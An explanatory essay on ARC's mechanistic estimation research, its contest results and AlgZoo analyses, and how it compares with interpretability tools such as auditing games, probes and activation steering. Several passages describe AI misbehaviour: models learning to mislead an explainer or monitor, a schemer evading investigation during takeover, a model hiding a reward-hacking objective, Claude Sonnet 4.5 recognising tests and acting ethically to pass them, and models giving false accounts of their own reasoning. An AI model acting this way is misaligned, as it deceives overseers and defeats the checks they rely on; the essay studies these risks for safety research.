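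ReLU isn't a polynomial, so the researchers tested ReLU networks experimentally. On networks of width 256 with four hidden layers, their best algorithms beat sampling across amounts of compute spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. With two hidden layers, the advantage was around a thousandfold. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads the sampler's inputs evenly instead of choosing them at random, improved on plain sampling by at most a factor of ten.

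These figures are counts of arithmetic operations. ARC's algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, because the researchers did not seriously try to optimise them for hardware. ARC expects more engineering would fix this.

To test rare events, the researchers replaced the last ReLU with a threshold that outputs 1 if a neuron's value exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. They gave the algorithm about as much compute as N = 5,695 runs, which makes 1/N about 1.8 × 10^-4. ARC's algorithm, with K = 3, had a typical relative error of under 30% for probabilities 100 times lower than 1/N. It beat every alternative the researchers tried until the probability was nearly 10,000 times lower than 1/N.

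This is the best evidence so far that an estimator can give a useful figure for an event that has never been observed. Getting the figure didn't require interpreting any neurons, so the result supports the claim that estimation doesn't require legibility. But random networks have no learned mechanisms that an estimator could miss, so the result can't show whether an estimator for a trained network could work without a complete explanation.

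### Half-spaces and other random problems

ARC has also beaten or matched sampling on other random problems. The first was to estimate what fraction of space lies in many random half-spaces at once, where each half-space is one side of a flat boundary through the origin. If 20 half-spaces were independent, a random point would lie in all of them with probability 2^-20, or about one in a million. The half-spaces aren't quite independent, though. Two that face directions 60 degrees apart share a third of all points instead of the quarter that independence would give.

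The solution in *Competing with sampling* is an algorithm that starts with a function equal to 1 everywhere and multiplies in one boundary at a time. After each step, it replaces the product with the closest polynomial of low degree, to keep the expression simple enough to work with. At the end, it calculates the polynomial's average exactly. According to *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, the algorithm can keep whatever is most likely to affect the final answer, because the kind of boundary still to come is known before the algorithm looks at the particular ones.

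The same approach works for the random logical formulas discussed earlier, but ARC has not yet matched sampling for the permanent of a random matrix of zeros and ones. The permanent counts the ways to pick a 1 from every row so that no two share a column.

All of these methods depend on knowing the probability distribution the problem was drawn from. In 2025, ARC had no general solution for half-spaces drawn from a lopsided Gaussian distribution, and it listed how to handle half-spaces chosen by a learning algorithm as an open question.

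### Deep networks and a public contest

Even for random MLPs, the method gets worse with depth. ARC conjectures that the squared error, relative to the output's variance, is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers. Doubling the depth would then multiply this bound by 16 when K is 4. In the experiments at width 256, the best versions did worse than sampling at eight layers once K reached 4. The method should beat sampling again in a wider network, but nobody knows whether mechanistic estimates can match sampling when depth grows without limit, or when a narrow network's output must be estimated very precisely.

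The Alignment Research Center (ARC) made this weakness the subject of a competition. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, it invited anyone to submit a better algorithm for random MLPs. Entrants could use sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic. AIcrowd hosted the contest and scored entries on their error and on how much of a fixed compute budget they used.

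The first prize round used networks with a width of 256 and 32 layers, and allowed enough compute for about 65,000 runs. Sampling did better than ARC had hoped. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods "tended to be based on variations of sampling". One entry suggests that a good sampler needs little information about the network. In *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, skye_nygaard (2026) ran every network on the same set of carefully spaced inputs, chosen without looking at any network's weights. This method scored 4.2 times better than the Monte Carlo reference on the public test networks.

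*Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32* (Henry, 2026) investigated why the mechanistic approach did badly. Cumulant propagation with K = 2, which tracks only means and covariances, had about 39 times the squared error of Henry's own sampling-based entry. The comparison puts cumulant propagation at a disadvantage, because this version uses about as much compute as a few hundred runs and leaves most of the compute budget unused. When Henry gave the algorithm the true means and covariances going into the last layer, its error there was slightly lower than the sampling entry's total error. So means and covariances describe a deep layer well enough, but small errors accumulate in the layers before it.

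Henry then corrected one kind of statistic at a time, at every layer. Correcting the means removed nearly all of the accumulated error. Correcting the covariances made the final estimate worse, because the errors in the covariances had been partly cancelling those in the means. Improving an estimator one part at a time can therefore make its final estimate less accurate. Corrections fitted to the algorithm's own accumulated errors made it about eight times more accurate, but they relied on statistics from 4,096 sampled runs of each network, and the result was still well behind the sampling entry.

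For the second round, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) made the networks wider and shallower, with a width of 1,024 and 16 layers, to give cumulant methods a better chance. It also offered separate prizes for ideas. According to its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, ARC is less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling. The second round closed on 17 October 2026, and a participant on the contest's forum gave 15 November as the date for announcing the winners. There seem to be no published final results for either round yet.

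The first round gives some reason to doubt ARC's plan, because ARC wants to build its methods for trained networks on its methods for random ones, and many trained networks are deep. But this evidence is limited, because ARC argues that mechanistic estimators can beat sampling by using structure, and the networks in this round have none.

### Why training breaks the method

ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, because every network starts out random. The inductive step would update the estimator each time training changes the weights, and ARC doesn't have that step yet.

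Training breaks cumulant propagation because it can make a few high-order cumulants matter as much as the low-order ones. Suppose a layer has 256 neurons, and training has made the number of negative values among ten of them always even, while the signs of any nine of the ten behave like independent coin flips. The product of the ten signs is then always 1. Every cumulant of those signs up to the ninth order matches that of independent signs, and only one tenth-order cumulant differs. An algorithm that stops at the fourth order would predict that the product averages zero. It also couldn't check every group of ten neurons, because there are about 3 × 10^17 of them.

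In this example, good advice would take only 80 bits, enough to name ten neurons out of 256. The algorithm could then track the cumulant of those ten neurons along with the usual low-order ones. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* suggests roughly this kind of advice. It would identify the high-order cumulants to track, and would change a little with each training step. A person could read "these ten neurons" but wouldn't need to know what the neurons represent. However, real training might create millions of such patterns, and the advice would have to include every one that affects the answer.

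ARC has tried a small version of the problem, using a network with two layers of weights and a very wide hidden layer between them. The first layer's weights are random, and training sets only the second layer's. ARC approximates the network's final sum by a polynomial of high degree and puts its coefficients into the advice. If the hidden layer is wide enough, the coefficients fit in the advice, and ARC believes an algorithm could learn them during training. To get the average output, the estimator must then add up an infinite series of combinations of those coefficients. *Competing with sampling* reported that brute force could sum the series if the hidden layer was vastly wider than the input, and that more realistic widths would need a cleverer method that ARC was still working on.

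Researchers have also begun to train networks against mechanistic estimates. The 2026 paper trained a small MLP to imitate a larger random one with a width of 16, using cumulant propagation instead of samples to measure the error. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. The researchers suspect that the estimates got worse as the smaller network stopped being random. Fischer and colleagues had already used means and covariances in 2022 to train small networks on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits. Such low-order statistics can therefore be enough for some trained networks, although classifying digits well is a much easier test than estimating a rare failure.

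### AlgZoo's ten-parameter network

Another approach to trained networks is to study ones small enough that a person might explain them completely. ARC published the AlgZoo collection for this purpose. Language models can easily do its tasks, so ARC argues that anyone who hopes to fully understand a language model should first be able to fully understand these networks.

ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They are recurrent networks, which read the list one number at a time and keep a few hidden values as they go:

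new hidden values = ReLU(A × old hidden values + B × next number).

A and B are matrices of learned weights. After the last number, a third matrix turns the hidden values into a score for each position, and the network's answer is the position with the highest score.

The smallest of the three networks that ARC describes in detail has two hidden neurons and ten parameters. It takes two numbers as input and has to identify the second-largest, which is the smaller of the two. It gets this wrong on about one in 13,000 inputs.

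ARC's explanation uses the fact that a ReLU network is piecewise linear. If the two numbers are x₀ and x₁, the difference between the network's two scores has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive and take different values in each of six wedge-shaped regions. In four regions, the larger coefficient always favors the right answer. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ are equal to within about one part in 2,048, so the network is right unless x₀ and x₁ are almost the same. By geometry, this small difference between a₀ and a₁ gives an error rate of 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000.

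A sampler would need tens of thousands of runs to do as well as these few calculations. The explanation has about 40 bits of surprise: 14 for the signs of the ten weights and the rough sizes of four of them, 4 for the regions where one coefficient is larger, and 22 for the two near-equalities. The researchers also learned from the analysis how to build a network by hand that is always right, using only 1 and −1 as weights.

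The second network has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. It already has too many regions for ARC to accept a list of them as an explanation. The researchers found that some parts of the network are nearly mirror images of others, which let them analyse many regions together. Their estimates were about as efficient as sampling, and ARC thinks it more or less fully understands the network, though it is less sure than with the first. The researchers were again able to build a better network by hand, with 99.99% accuracy.

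### Half-reading a network with 432 parameters

The third network has 16 hidden neurons, takes ten numbers as input, and is right 95.3% of the time. Checking its regions one by one is infeasible, so the researchers looked for features, much as other interpretability researchers would.

Some of the neurons are very easy to interpret. Neuron 2 holds approximately the largest number before the latest one, or zero if all of those earlier numbers are negative. Neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds that maximum. Neuron 7 holds the gap between the largest number so far and the latest one. Neurons 6 and 1 hold similar gaps, but neuron 6 leaves out the second-to-last number when finding the maximum, and neuron 1 leaves out the third-to-last.

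ARC calls these "leave-one-out-maximum" features, and they would help the network find the second-largest number. If the network has just read 3, 9 and 5, neuron 7 holds 9 − 5 = 4, which shows that an earlier number was larger than 5. Neuron 6 leaves out the 9 and holds 5 − 5 = 0, which shows that no other number was larger, so the 5 is the second-largest. The researchers also built a network by hand that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima with 22 hidden neurons and is right 99% of the time.

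The researchers found out what five neurons do, why that is useful, and how to build a more accurate network on the same principle. This would be a success by most interpretability standards, but they still couldn't deduce that the trained network is right 95.3% of the time.

One obstacle was the other 11 neurons. The researchers could separate the five readable neurons from the rest because those five have few strong connections, but most of the other 11 connect to many neurons. The hand-built network didn't help much with the other 11, because the researchers couldn't match most of the trained neurons to its parts. The descriptions of the readable neurons are also approximate, with larger errors for the more complicated ones, and ARC had no way to account for these errors.

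The hand-built network fails about 1% of the time, while the trained one fails 4.7% of the time. An estimate that assumed the trained network did the same thing as the hand-built one would therefore miss most of its failures. The missed failures must come from the dense neurons or from small differences between the readable neurons and their descriptions. An estimate of the failure rate has to account for both, even though an explanation of what the network does can reasonably leave them out.

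Sampling is also hard to match here. A thousand runs of this tiny network give its accuracy to within about 0.7 percentage points, so a mechanistic estimate has very little compute to work with. ARC expects that a successful method would have to be mostly algorithmic and combine features with the symmetry-based region checking ARC used on the smaller networks. ARC has challenged other researchers to match sampling on this network, and suggests scoring methods by adding noise to the weights and averaging the squared error over many noisy versions.

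ARC hadn't met its own challenge by August 2026. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano wrote that explaining the AlgZoo models would be "a huge milestone", and that he didn't think other mechanistic interpretability methods could handle them either.

One commenter replied that they had already done it. According to a summary they had Anthropic's model Fable write, the 432-parameter network makes mistakes only when two numbers next to each other in the ranking are too close to tell apart. Adding up these near-ties gave an accuracy of 0.953019, exactly the same as the figure from random sampling. Even a million random runs would give an accuracy that was off by about 0.0002, so a figure deduced separately from the weights shouldn't match the sampled one to six decimal places. The two would match exactly if the calculation had sorted the sampled mistakes into categories and then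 added them up again. The commenter had kept the code private, so readers couldn't check whether it did this. Near-ties may well explain where the network fails, but if the total came from samples, the commenter hadn't deduced how often it fails.

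## Whether an explanation nobody can read can be trusted

If the commenter's code were public, other researchers could read it and see where the total came from. They couldn't check ARC's explanations this way, because nobody could follow them even if they were public. A user would get a number from an estimator and have to decide whether to believe it.

### What the user would find out

In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano said that if a chess program wasn't trying, the only sign of this from an estimator would be a lower predicted chance of winning. He expects the estimate to fall because a good explanation has to include whatever about trying makes the program win more often. The estimator would provide even the rules of chess only in answer to a precise question.

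Christiano would look for an attempted takeover in the same way. The user would ask how likely an investigation of some incident is to find something terrible, and the probability should jump when the model starts trying to take over. This fails if the model can take over so discreetly that the investigation would find nothing. His partial remedy is to ask about a hypothetical investigation at the most damning moment, with all the AI systems shut down. He thinks this would solve most of the problem but would still be "far from bulletproof".

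To close the remaining gap, ARC would have to detect when an output looks good for the wrong reason, such as when a camera shows a smiling face because someone has tampered with it. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says its author "can't even begin to articulate" how it would work and doubts that any colleague could spell it out. Work on mechanistic anomaly detection is mostly on hold.

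### One overlooked fact

The numbers could also be wrong in a way that no stated margin of error would reveal. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) illustrates this with prime numbers. A random whole number below N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If we treat "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent, there should be about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes below N that differ by 2, and infinitely many such pairs overall with probability 1. Mathematicians think this is roughly right, although known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%.

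The same reasoning, applied to x and x + 1, predicts about 5,200 pairs of neighbouring primes below a million, and again infinitely many in all with probability 1. In fact there is only one pair, 2 and 3, because one of any two neighbours is even. Christiano, Neyman and Xu explain that such probabilities account for bad luck but not for the chance that someone will later notice a relation the argument missed. They call such an argument defeasible, meaning open to revision.

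A formal proof can be as unreadable as a heuristic explanation. It might have a billion steps, but a short program can check each one against fixed rules, and a user who trusts that program doesn't need to trust whoever wrote the proof. The user still has to check that the theorem covers the property they care about, but once the proof passes, no later discovery about the network can overturn it.

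A computer can confirm that the estimator correctly turned a heuristic explanation into a number, but it can't confirm that the explanation left nothing out. Most interpretability research is also open to revision, but people can at least read it, which they couldn't do with ARC's explanations. ARC hopes to make up for this by searching for structure so thoroughly that further revision is unlikely, but users would then have to trust the search.

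### True arguments that mislead

A biased search can mislead an estimator even if everything it finds is true. An example in Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, shows how easily this could happen. The task is to estimate the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the whole numbers from 101 to 120. With no further information, each digit is expected to average 4.5, so the initial estimate is 90. Each proof of a single digit then replaces one 4.5 with the true value. After all twenty proofs, the estimate equals the correct sum, 78.

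If someone supplies only the proofs for the nine digits that are 5 or higher, the estimate rises to 109.5. If they supply only the other eleven, it falls to 58.5. Both estimates are further from 78 than the original guess, though every proof is correct. Ordinary proofs don't have this weakness, because a proved bound stays true regardless of who chose to prove it.

Letting two opponents argue doesn't solve the problem. Christiano, Neyman and Xu consider sums in which a third of the terms are 2 and the rest are −1, so the terms average zero. One debater reveals only 2s and the other only −1s. If they take turns, each exchange raises a simple total of the revealed terms by 1, because each 2 moves the total further than each −1. To correct for this, the estimator would need information about how the debaters chose their arguments, which the arguments alone don't provide.

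Christiano, Neyman and Xu think that the most severe failures affect only "poorly behaved" quantities, such as infinite sums that depend on delicate cancellation. They write that if cherry-picking caused similar trouble for every quantity, it would call their whole project into question. It isn't clear whether a network's probability of catastrophe is poorly behaved in this sense.

### Why ARC would accept advice it can't verify

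*Competing with sampling* argues that the estimator doesn't need to verify its advice before using it, at least when an explaining algorithm builds the advice during training. The developer needs accurate estimates, and if the whole procedure is accurate on average over training runs, the developer can rely on it without checking each piece of advice.

ARC also thinks that some correct advice can't be verified without a lot of computation. Its example is a training algorithm that tries a huge number of random networks and keeps an unlucky one, whose average output is by chance much higher than you would expect from its structure. The explaining algorithm has access to the search, so it can record in the advice that the network is unlucky. But it has no short proof of this, so the estimator must either accept the claim without proof or ignore it.

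Doing without it would take much more computation. Suppose the weights take up 100 bits and each of the 2^100 possible networks behaves like an unrelated random function. The most extreme of these networks has an average output about 11.5 standard deviations from the expected value. An estimator that treated it as an ordinary random function would have a squared error about 130 times the usual size, and would need roughly 130 times as much computation to correct it. In general, ARC estimates that verifiable advice would multiply the estimator's running time by about the number of parameters in the network. For a network with a trillion parameters, an estimate that should take as much computation as 10,000 runs of the network would instead take as much as 10^16 runs, which ARC doesn't expect anyone to be able to perform.

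The argument about the unlucky network is convincing, but the guarantee that replaces verification is weaker than it sounds, because it covers an average over many networks and developers release only one. Suppose that networks from a certain training process usually fail once in a million requests, but one training run in 100,000 produces a network that fails once in a thousand. With a budget of 10,000 runs per estimate, an estimator that always outputs one in a million has an average squared error about a tenth of what the matching sampling principle allows. Yet a developer who got the bad network could have seen about ten failures by running it 10,000 times.

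### A network trained to mislead its explainer

An average over training runs protects better against deceptive networks when training often produces them, because the estimator then has to be right about most of them. The train-and-explain form of the principle covers even training algorithms designed to mislead. But it allows a different explaining algorithm for each training algorithm, so an explainer that works for ordinary training could fail for a process built to defeat it.

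ARC's plan might create such a process. ARC wants to train networks to lower the estimated probability of catastrophe, which makes the explainer and the estimator part of the training algorithm. Training can then lower the estimate by removing the danger, or by moving it into relations that the explainer doesn't track. An estimator limited to low-order statistics would miss, for example, the relation between the ten neurons whose signs always multiply to 1.

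A commenter on *Returning to ARC* asked why models wouldn't learn to game the explainer as they now learn to game tests. Christiano replied that a deceptive model can behave exactly like a good one throughout training, so no score based on behaviour alone can separate them. A score based on mechanisms could penalise the reasoning that would lead to bad behaviour later. ARC would still test its algorithms against the case of a schemer that wants a low score. Christiano's argument is a good reason to prefer a working explainer to a behavioural test, but it doesn't show that the explainer would keep working while models were trained against it.

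According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, trusting such an explanation would require the explainer to add every fact the network learned to the advice, so that any plan relying on that fact would raise the estimate. The estimator would also have to divide the network into simple pieces that can't "conspire". The author considers it "very loosely correct" to describe this as training a second model that everyone knows to be honest. He judges whether pieces can conspire by whether they are independent. In ARC's methods, however, "independent" often means only that nobody has found a relation between the pieces, and that is least safe to rely on when a network has been trained to mislead the explainer.

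### Testing an estimator without reading its explanation

The most direct test is to compare estimates with counts from actual runs. The tester can use much more computation than the estimator. Wu and Hilton, for example, used 4.3 billion runs to check methods limited to 65,536. With a billion runs, a tester can measure a probability of 10^-8 to within about 30%. Good agreement at that level is evidence that the method handles the mechanisms behind common failures. But a test of this size would almost certainly miss the detector's fourth route to an alarm, which is triggered once in a trillion runs.

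Testers could also plant a rare mechanism whose probability they know. They might train a network to misbehave only when 40 random bits of its input match a secret pattern, which happens with probability 2^-40, or about one in a trillion. A good estimate should be close to that. ARC expects that explanations will have to develop alongside the model, partly to account for backdoors. A useful version of the test would therefore compare an explainer that had access to the training that planted the mechanism with one that had only the finished weights.

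Even an explainer that found all of 50 planted mechanisms could still be missing up to about 6% of mechanisms like them, by the same rule that bounds a failure rate after a run of successes. Mechanisms that nobody planted may also be harder to find, because a person designs a trigger as one compact thing, whereas training might spread one across general abilities such as planning and memory. It is too early to run this test on ARC's methods, which can't yet match sampling on the 432-parameter network that finds the second-largest number.

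Another check is to add noise to the weights and see whether the estimates follow the changes in the network's behaviour. ARC suggests this for its AlgZoo networks, and Wu did it with a small transformer. An estimator that was right about one network by luck is unlikely to be right about a hundred variants of it. For rare events, though, the noise may remove the behaviour being tested. A trigger that depends on 40 bits all matching could easily stop working when the weights change slightly, and the estimator would then be right about a network that no longer had the dangerous behaviour.

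Held-out questions, chosen after the explainer has fixed its advice, prevent the advice from simply listing the answers. They work well for typical questions. But if the network misbehaves in one context out of a billion, a set of 10,000 random contexts has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of including it. Testers could pick suspicious contexts by hand, but they would need some idea of which contexts to suspect.

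Some checks don't require running the network. Christiano, Neyman and Xu give an example in which cumulant propagation produces an impossible answer. X, Y and Z each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. X and Y have a covariance of 0.9, as do Y and Z, but nobody has calculated the covariance of X and Z. If the method assumes it is 0, it estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as −1.2. A square can't be negative, so anyone can tell that 0 was a bad guess. A better guess, 0.81, gives an average of 0.42.

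Christiano, Hilton and colleagues propose a related standard, that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. They warn that an estimator could meet this standard artificially by treating questions about its own estimates as a special case. Consistency is also a weak requirement, because an estimator that always returned zero for the probability of catastrophe could be consistent.

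### Readable explanations that are wrong

Being able to read an explanation is still not enough reason to trust it. The Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century machine that seemed to play chess, had a human player hidden inside. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), the most convincing part of the demonstration was the look inside the machine.

Language models produce convincing false explanations too. Lindsey and colleagues documented two cases in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one group of features computed the approximate size of the answer while another computed its last digit. But when the researchers asked how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. In the other case, the user suggested an answer to a calculation involving the cosine of a large number. The model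 wrote out what looked like a calculation, but its features showed that it was working backwards from the user's answer. The researchers discovered both false explanations by examining the model's internals, so the cases are stronger evidence against trusting a model's account of itself than against trusting interpretability.

Interpretability tools can have the same weakness. A natural language autoencoder turns an activation into a written description, then tries to rebuild the activation from that description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that a successful reconstruction shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the activation. The description could still be wrong about what the activation does in the network. The argument shows a weakness in the test but doesn't establish how often such descriptions are wrong.

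Researchers usually test an explanation by intervening on the network. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, requires causal tests, such as switching off part of a network or replacing its activations, because an explanation can sound plausible without matching the computation. Lindsey and colleagues ran such a test when they replaced a model's representation of Texas with that of California, and the model answered Sacramento. But researchers have to run these tests on particular inputs, so a readable explanation can pass them and still be wrong about inputs that nobody tried. This is also the main problem with checking an estimator by counting.

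### Questions nobody thought to ask

The strongest reason to want an explanation people can read is that people notice things they weren't looking for. Imagine a chess program that deliberately loses to one opponent, whom it meets once in 10,000 games, and wins 90% of its other games. If a user asks how often the program wins, an excellent estimator will return 89.991%, and the user will suspect nothing. If the user asks about games against that opponent, it will return zero. A researcher studying how the program chooses its openings might stumble on a feature that detects the opponent's name and wonder what it is for.

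ARC has a partial answer, because a computer can query an estimator many times. In ARC's plan, a red team would search for the input distribution with the highest estimated chance of catastrophe, and this might find the opponent even if nobody had suspected it. But the search needs a formal test of what counts as bad. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, the commenter who had asked about gaming the explainer made a similar point by distinguishing verification from validation. A mechanistic analysis might verify that a model meets some formal condition, but someone still has to judge whether it was the right condition.

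Someone who can read an explanation can examine something odd before deciding whether it is bad. In a large model, though, they would have to look in the right place, and Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

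## What partial progress is worth in each programme

Understanding how a model handles a quarter of prompts isn't enough to estimate how often it will fail, but it can be enough to reveal a problem. Interpretability researchers already have several practical results that didn't require a complete account of a network. ARC's estimators have so far given good estimates only for random networks and for trained networks too small to be useful. Interpretability has produced more working tools, although the most successful of them depend on surprisingly little understanding.

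### Searching for a hidden objective

In an "auditing game" that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, a red team trained a language model to exploit known biases in the reward model, the program that scores a model's answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Other teams, who didn't know the objective, investigated the model with behavioural tests, interpretability tools and searches of its training data. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that several teams found the objective but relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without access to the data failed.

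People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* therefore had AI agents play it many times. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and searches of the training data were both key to winning. One agent used an interpretability tool to hypothesise that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing the model. The agent needed only a lead it could check, so nobody had to trace a circuit. The success rates may overstate the agents' ability, though, because Anthropic also used this game to develop them.

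Later tests with more models were less encouraging. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty. An AI investigator that could only chat with a model identified its behaviour 35.5% of the time. The most useful extra tool raised this to 58.0% without anyone looking inside the network. It used another model to write varied text openings for the tested model to continue.

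Tools that read or changed the target's activations helped less. On one group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from examples of the behaviour, they made almost no difference. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any kind of model. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the investigator sometimes failed to use good evidence from a tool, often because it couldn't separate the evidence from noise.

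Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave each of 61 small models one of three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines when a conversation turned to military matters. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. The success of four interpretability methods still varied widely with the training method. The habit was often harder to detect when the researchers mixed it into the model's original training data, which is more realistic than adding it afterwards.

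Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, searched for odd things that ordinary models already did, rather than planting behaviours, then edited the prompts to find out why. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 answers, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

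They then asked another AI model to predict whether a given edit would change a behaviour. None of the three interpretability tools they tested, including sparse autoencoders, made its predictions more accurate. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the thing edited and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. One tool's descriptions stated the causal link for 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. The predictor could read activations but not change them, so the test doesn't show whether intervening on them would have helped. The result does suggest that success at finding planted objectives is weak evidence of an ability to explain natural failures.

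### Monitoring without an explanation

The most widely useful tool to come out of this work may be the probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations while the model runs. Developers train it on labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests. The simplest kind, a linear probe, takes a weighted sum of the activations. Developers don't need to know how the model computes the activations or what it does with them next.

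Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared linear probes with sparse autoencoders in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues expected a classifier built from a few readable features to ignore accidental patterns in the training data, and so to work better on unfamiliar prompts. They trained classifiers to recognise harmful requests and tested them on different datasets with jailbreaks the classifiers hadn't seen.

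The linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A classifier using one sparse-autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. One using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse when given the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations instead of the originals, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost information about harmfulness.

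The features did help Smith and colleagues notice a flaw in their data, where formatting differences such as closing brackets showed which requests were harmful. They kept sparse autoencoders for this kind of exploration but made research on improving them a lower priority. Peng, Movva and colleagues similarly argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders may be weak for acting on concepts researchers already know about, but are especially good for discovering ones they don't.

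Probes have since gone into commercial use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probes did about as well as a language model that read each prompt, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A combined system that passed only the uncertain cases to the language model missed fewer attacks than the language model alone, while using it for less than 10% of prompts.

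These probes also failed in ways that matter for rare events. Earlier designs trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. Kramár and colleagues largely fixed this with new designs, but their methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who kept adapting their prompts.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger result for a probe with about 350,000 parameters, less than a millionth as many as the model it monitors. The probe reads every token and keeps a running memory of the conversation. It detected 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a language model reading the text, when each was allowed to flag at most 5% of a set of difficult but harmless conversations. Blocking the attacks that the probe flagged would have cut the success rate of recorded attacks on the model from 8.27%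 to 0.56%. Because the attacks were recorded, the attackers had no chance to adapt to the probe.

A developer can use such a probe to stop misuse without explaining the model. The probes are therefore good evidence that access to a network's internals is valuable, but only weak evidence that partly understanding them is. They also reduce a risk without measuring how much of it remains. The 0.56% figure applies to the attacks in the test and is little guide to how the probes would handle a trigger that nobody included.

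### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

In one case, a little knowledge of a model's internals corrected a falsely low measurement. Anthropic's usual pre-release tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found a misalignment rate of 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's interpretability researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the activations associated with this recognition. When they subtracted that direction while the model ran, the measured rate rose to about 8%.

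Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind use this case in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* to argue that researchers can do important work without deep understanding. The researchers in this case had only a very incomplete idea of what was happening in the model, and sparse autoencoders, on which the field had spent years, did no better than simply subtracting the direction. The subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, so 8% isn't its true rate of misalignment either, but the result was enough to show that 0% was wrong.

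Nanda's team wants researchers to judge their work by "proxy tasks", objective tests that stand in for a safety goal. Examples include finding a planted objective and predicting which change to a prompt will stop a bad behaviour. The team spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders on measures such as how accurately they reconstructed activations, but afterwards couldn't say what a smaller error was worth. It now tries the simplest methods first. It thinks ambitious research should continue as one bet among several, and would judge it by the same practical tests.

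Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, argues the opposite in *An ambitious vision for interpretability*. He compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which gives an incomplete and sometimes misleading picture, and full understanding to using a proper debugger, which can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. He also expects future AI systems to be very different from current ones, so a fix that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. Someone who knows why the fix works has a better chance of predicting when it will fail.

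Gao says progress has been faster than the pragmatists acknowledge. In 2022, the best-known circuit for a simple language task had more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left out a large part of the network. His team's sparse models perform tasks of similar difficulty with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He admits the comparison isn't quite fair, because his team trained new models to be easy to interpret, while the 2022 researchers studied an existing one. He also admits that every current technique gets "a score of precisely zero" on the strictest tests of an explanation.

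A commenter on Gao's essay asked what full understanding could mean in practice. They argued that answering even one question about a model with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the network that might change the answer. They thought this was unattainable, and saw little difference between settling for good but uncertain answers and being pragmatic. ARC faces the same demand for completeness, but here it applies to explanations that people are supposed to read.

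Another commenter defended ambitious interpretability because partial methods can only achieve so much. If developers use a signal from the activations to correct a model, they also reward models whose faults the signal misses. A deeper explanation may be harder to evade and may let developers fix the cause. Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5 mostly avoided this problem by using the direction to test the model rather than to train it.

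The disagreement is partly about how safety research succeeds. In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic complained that large parts of the field no longer aim to solve misalignment. Someone replied that nearly all progress comes from modest improvements, and that these could greatly reduce the risk.

The pragmatists have the better record so far, but their method is weaker for failures too rare to sample, because proxy tasks depend on feedback. Researchers can check whether they have found a planted objective or stopped a common error, but they get no such feedback on a failure that their tests never trigger.

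### What an unfinished estimator could offer

In ARC's 2022 essay, Christiano wrote that a decisive solution to alignment made up only a minority of the total impact he expected from ARC's work. He listed several "consolation prizes" in case researchers learned to define and use explanations but couldn't always find them. These included algorithms that often work in practice, concrete examples of behaviour that seems impossible to explain, and a precise goal for interpretability with a way to measure progress towards it.

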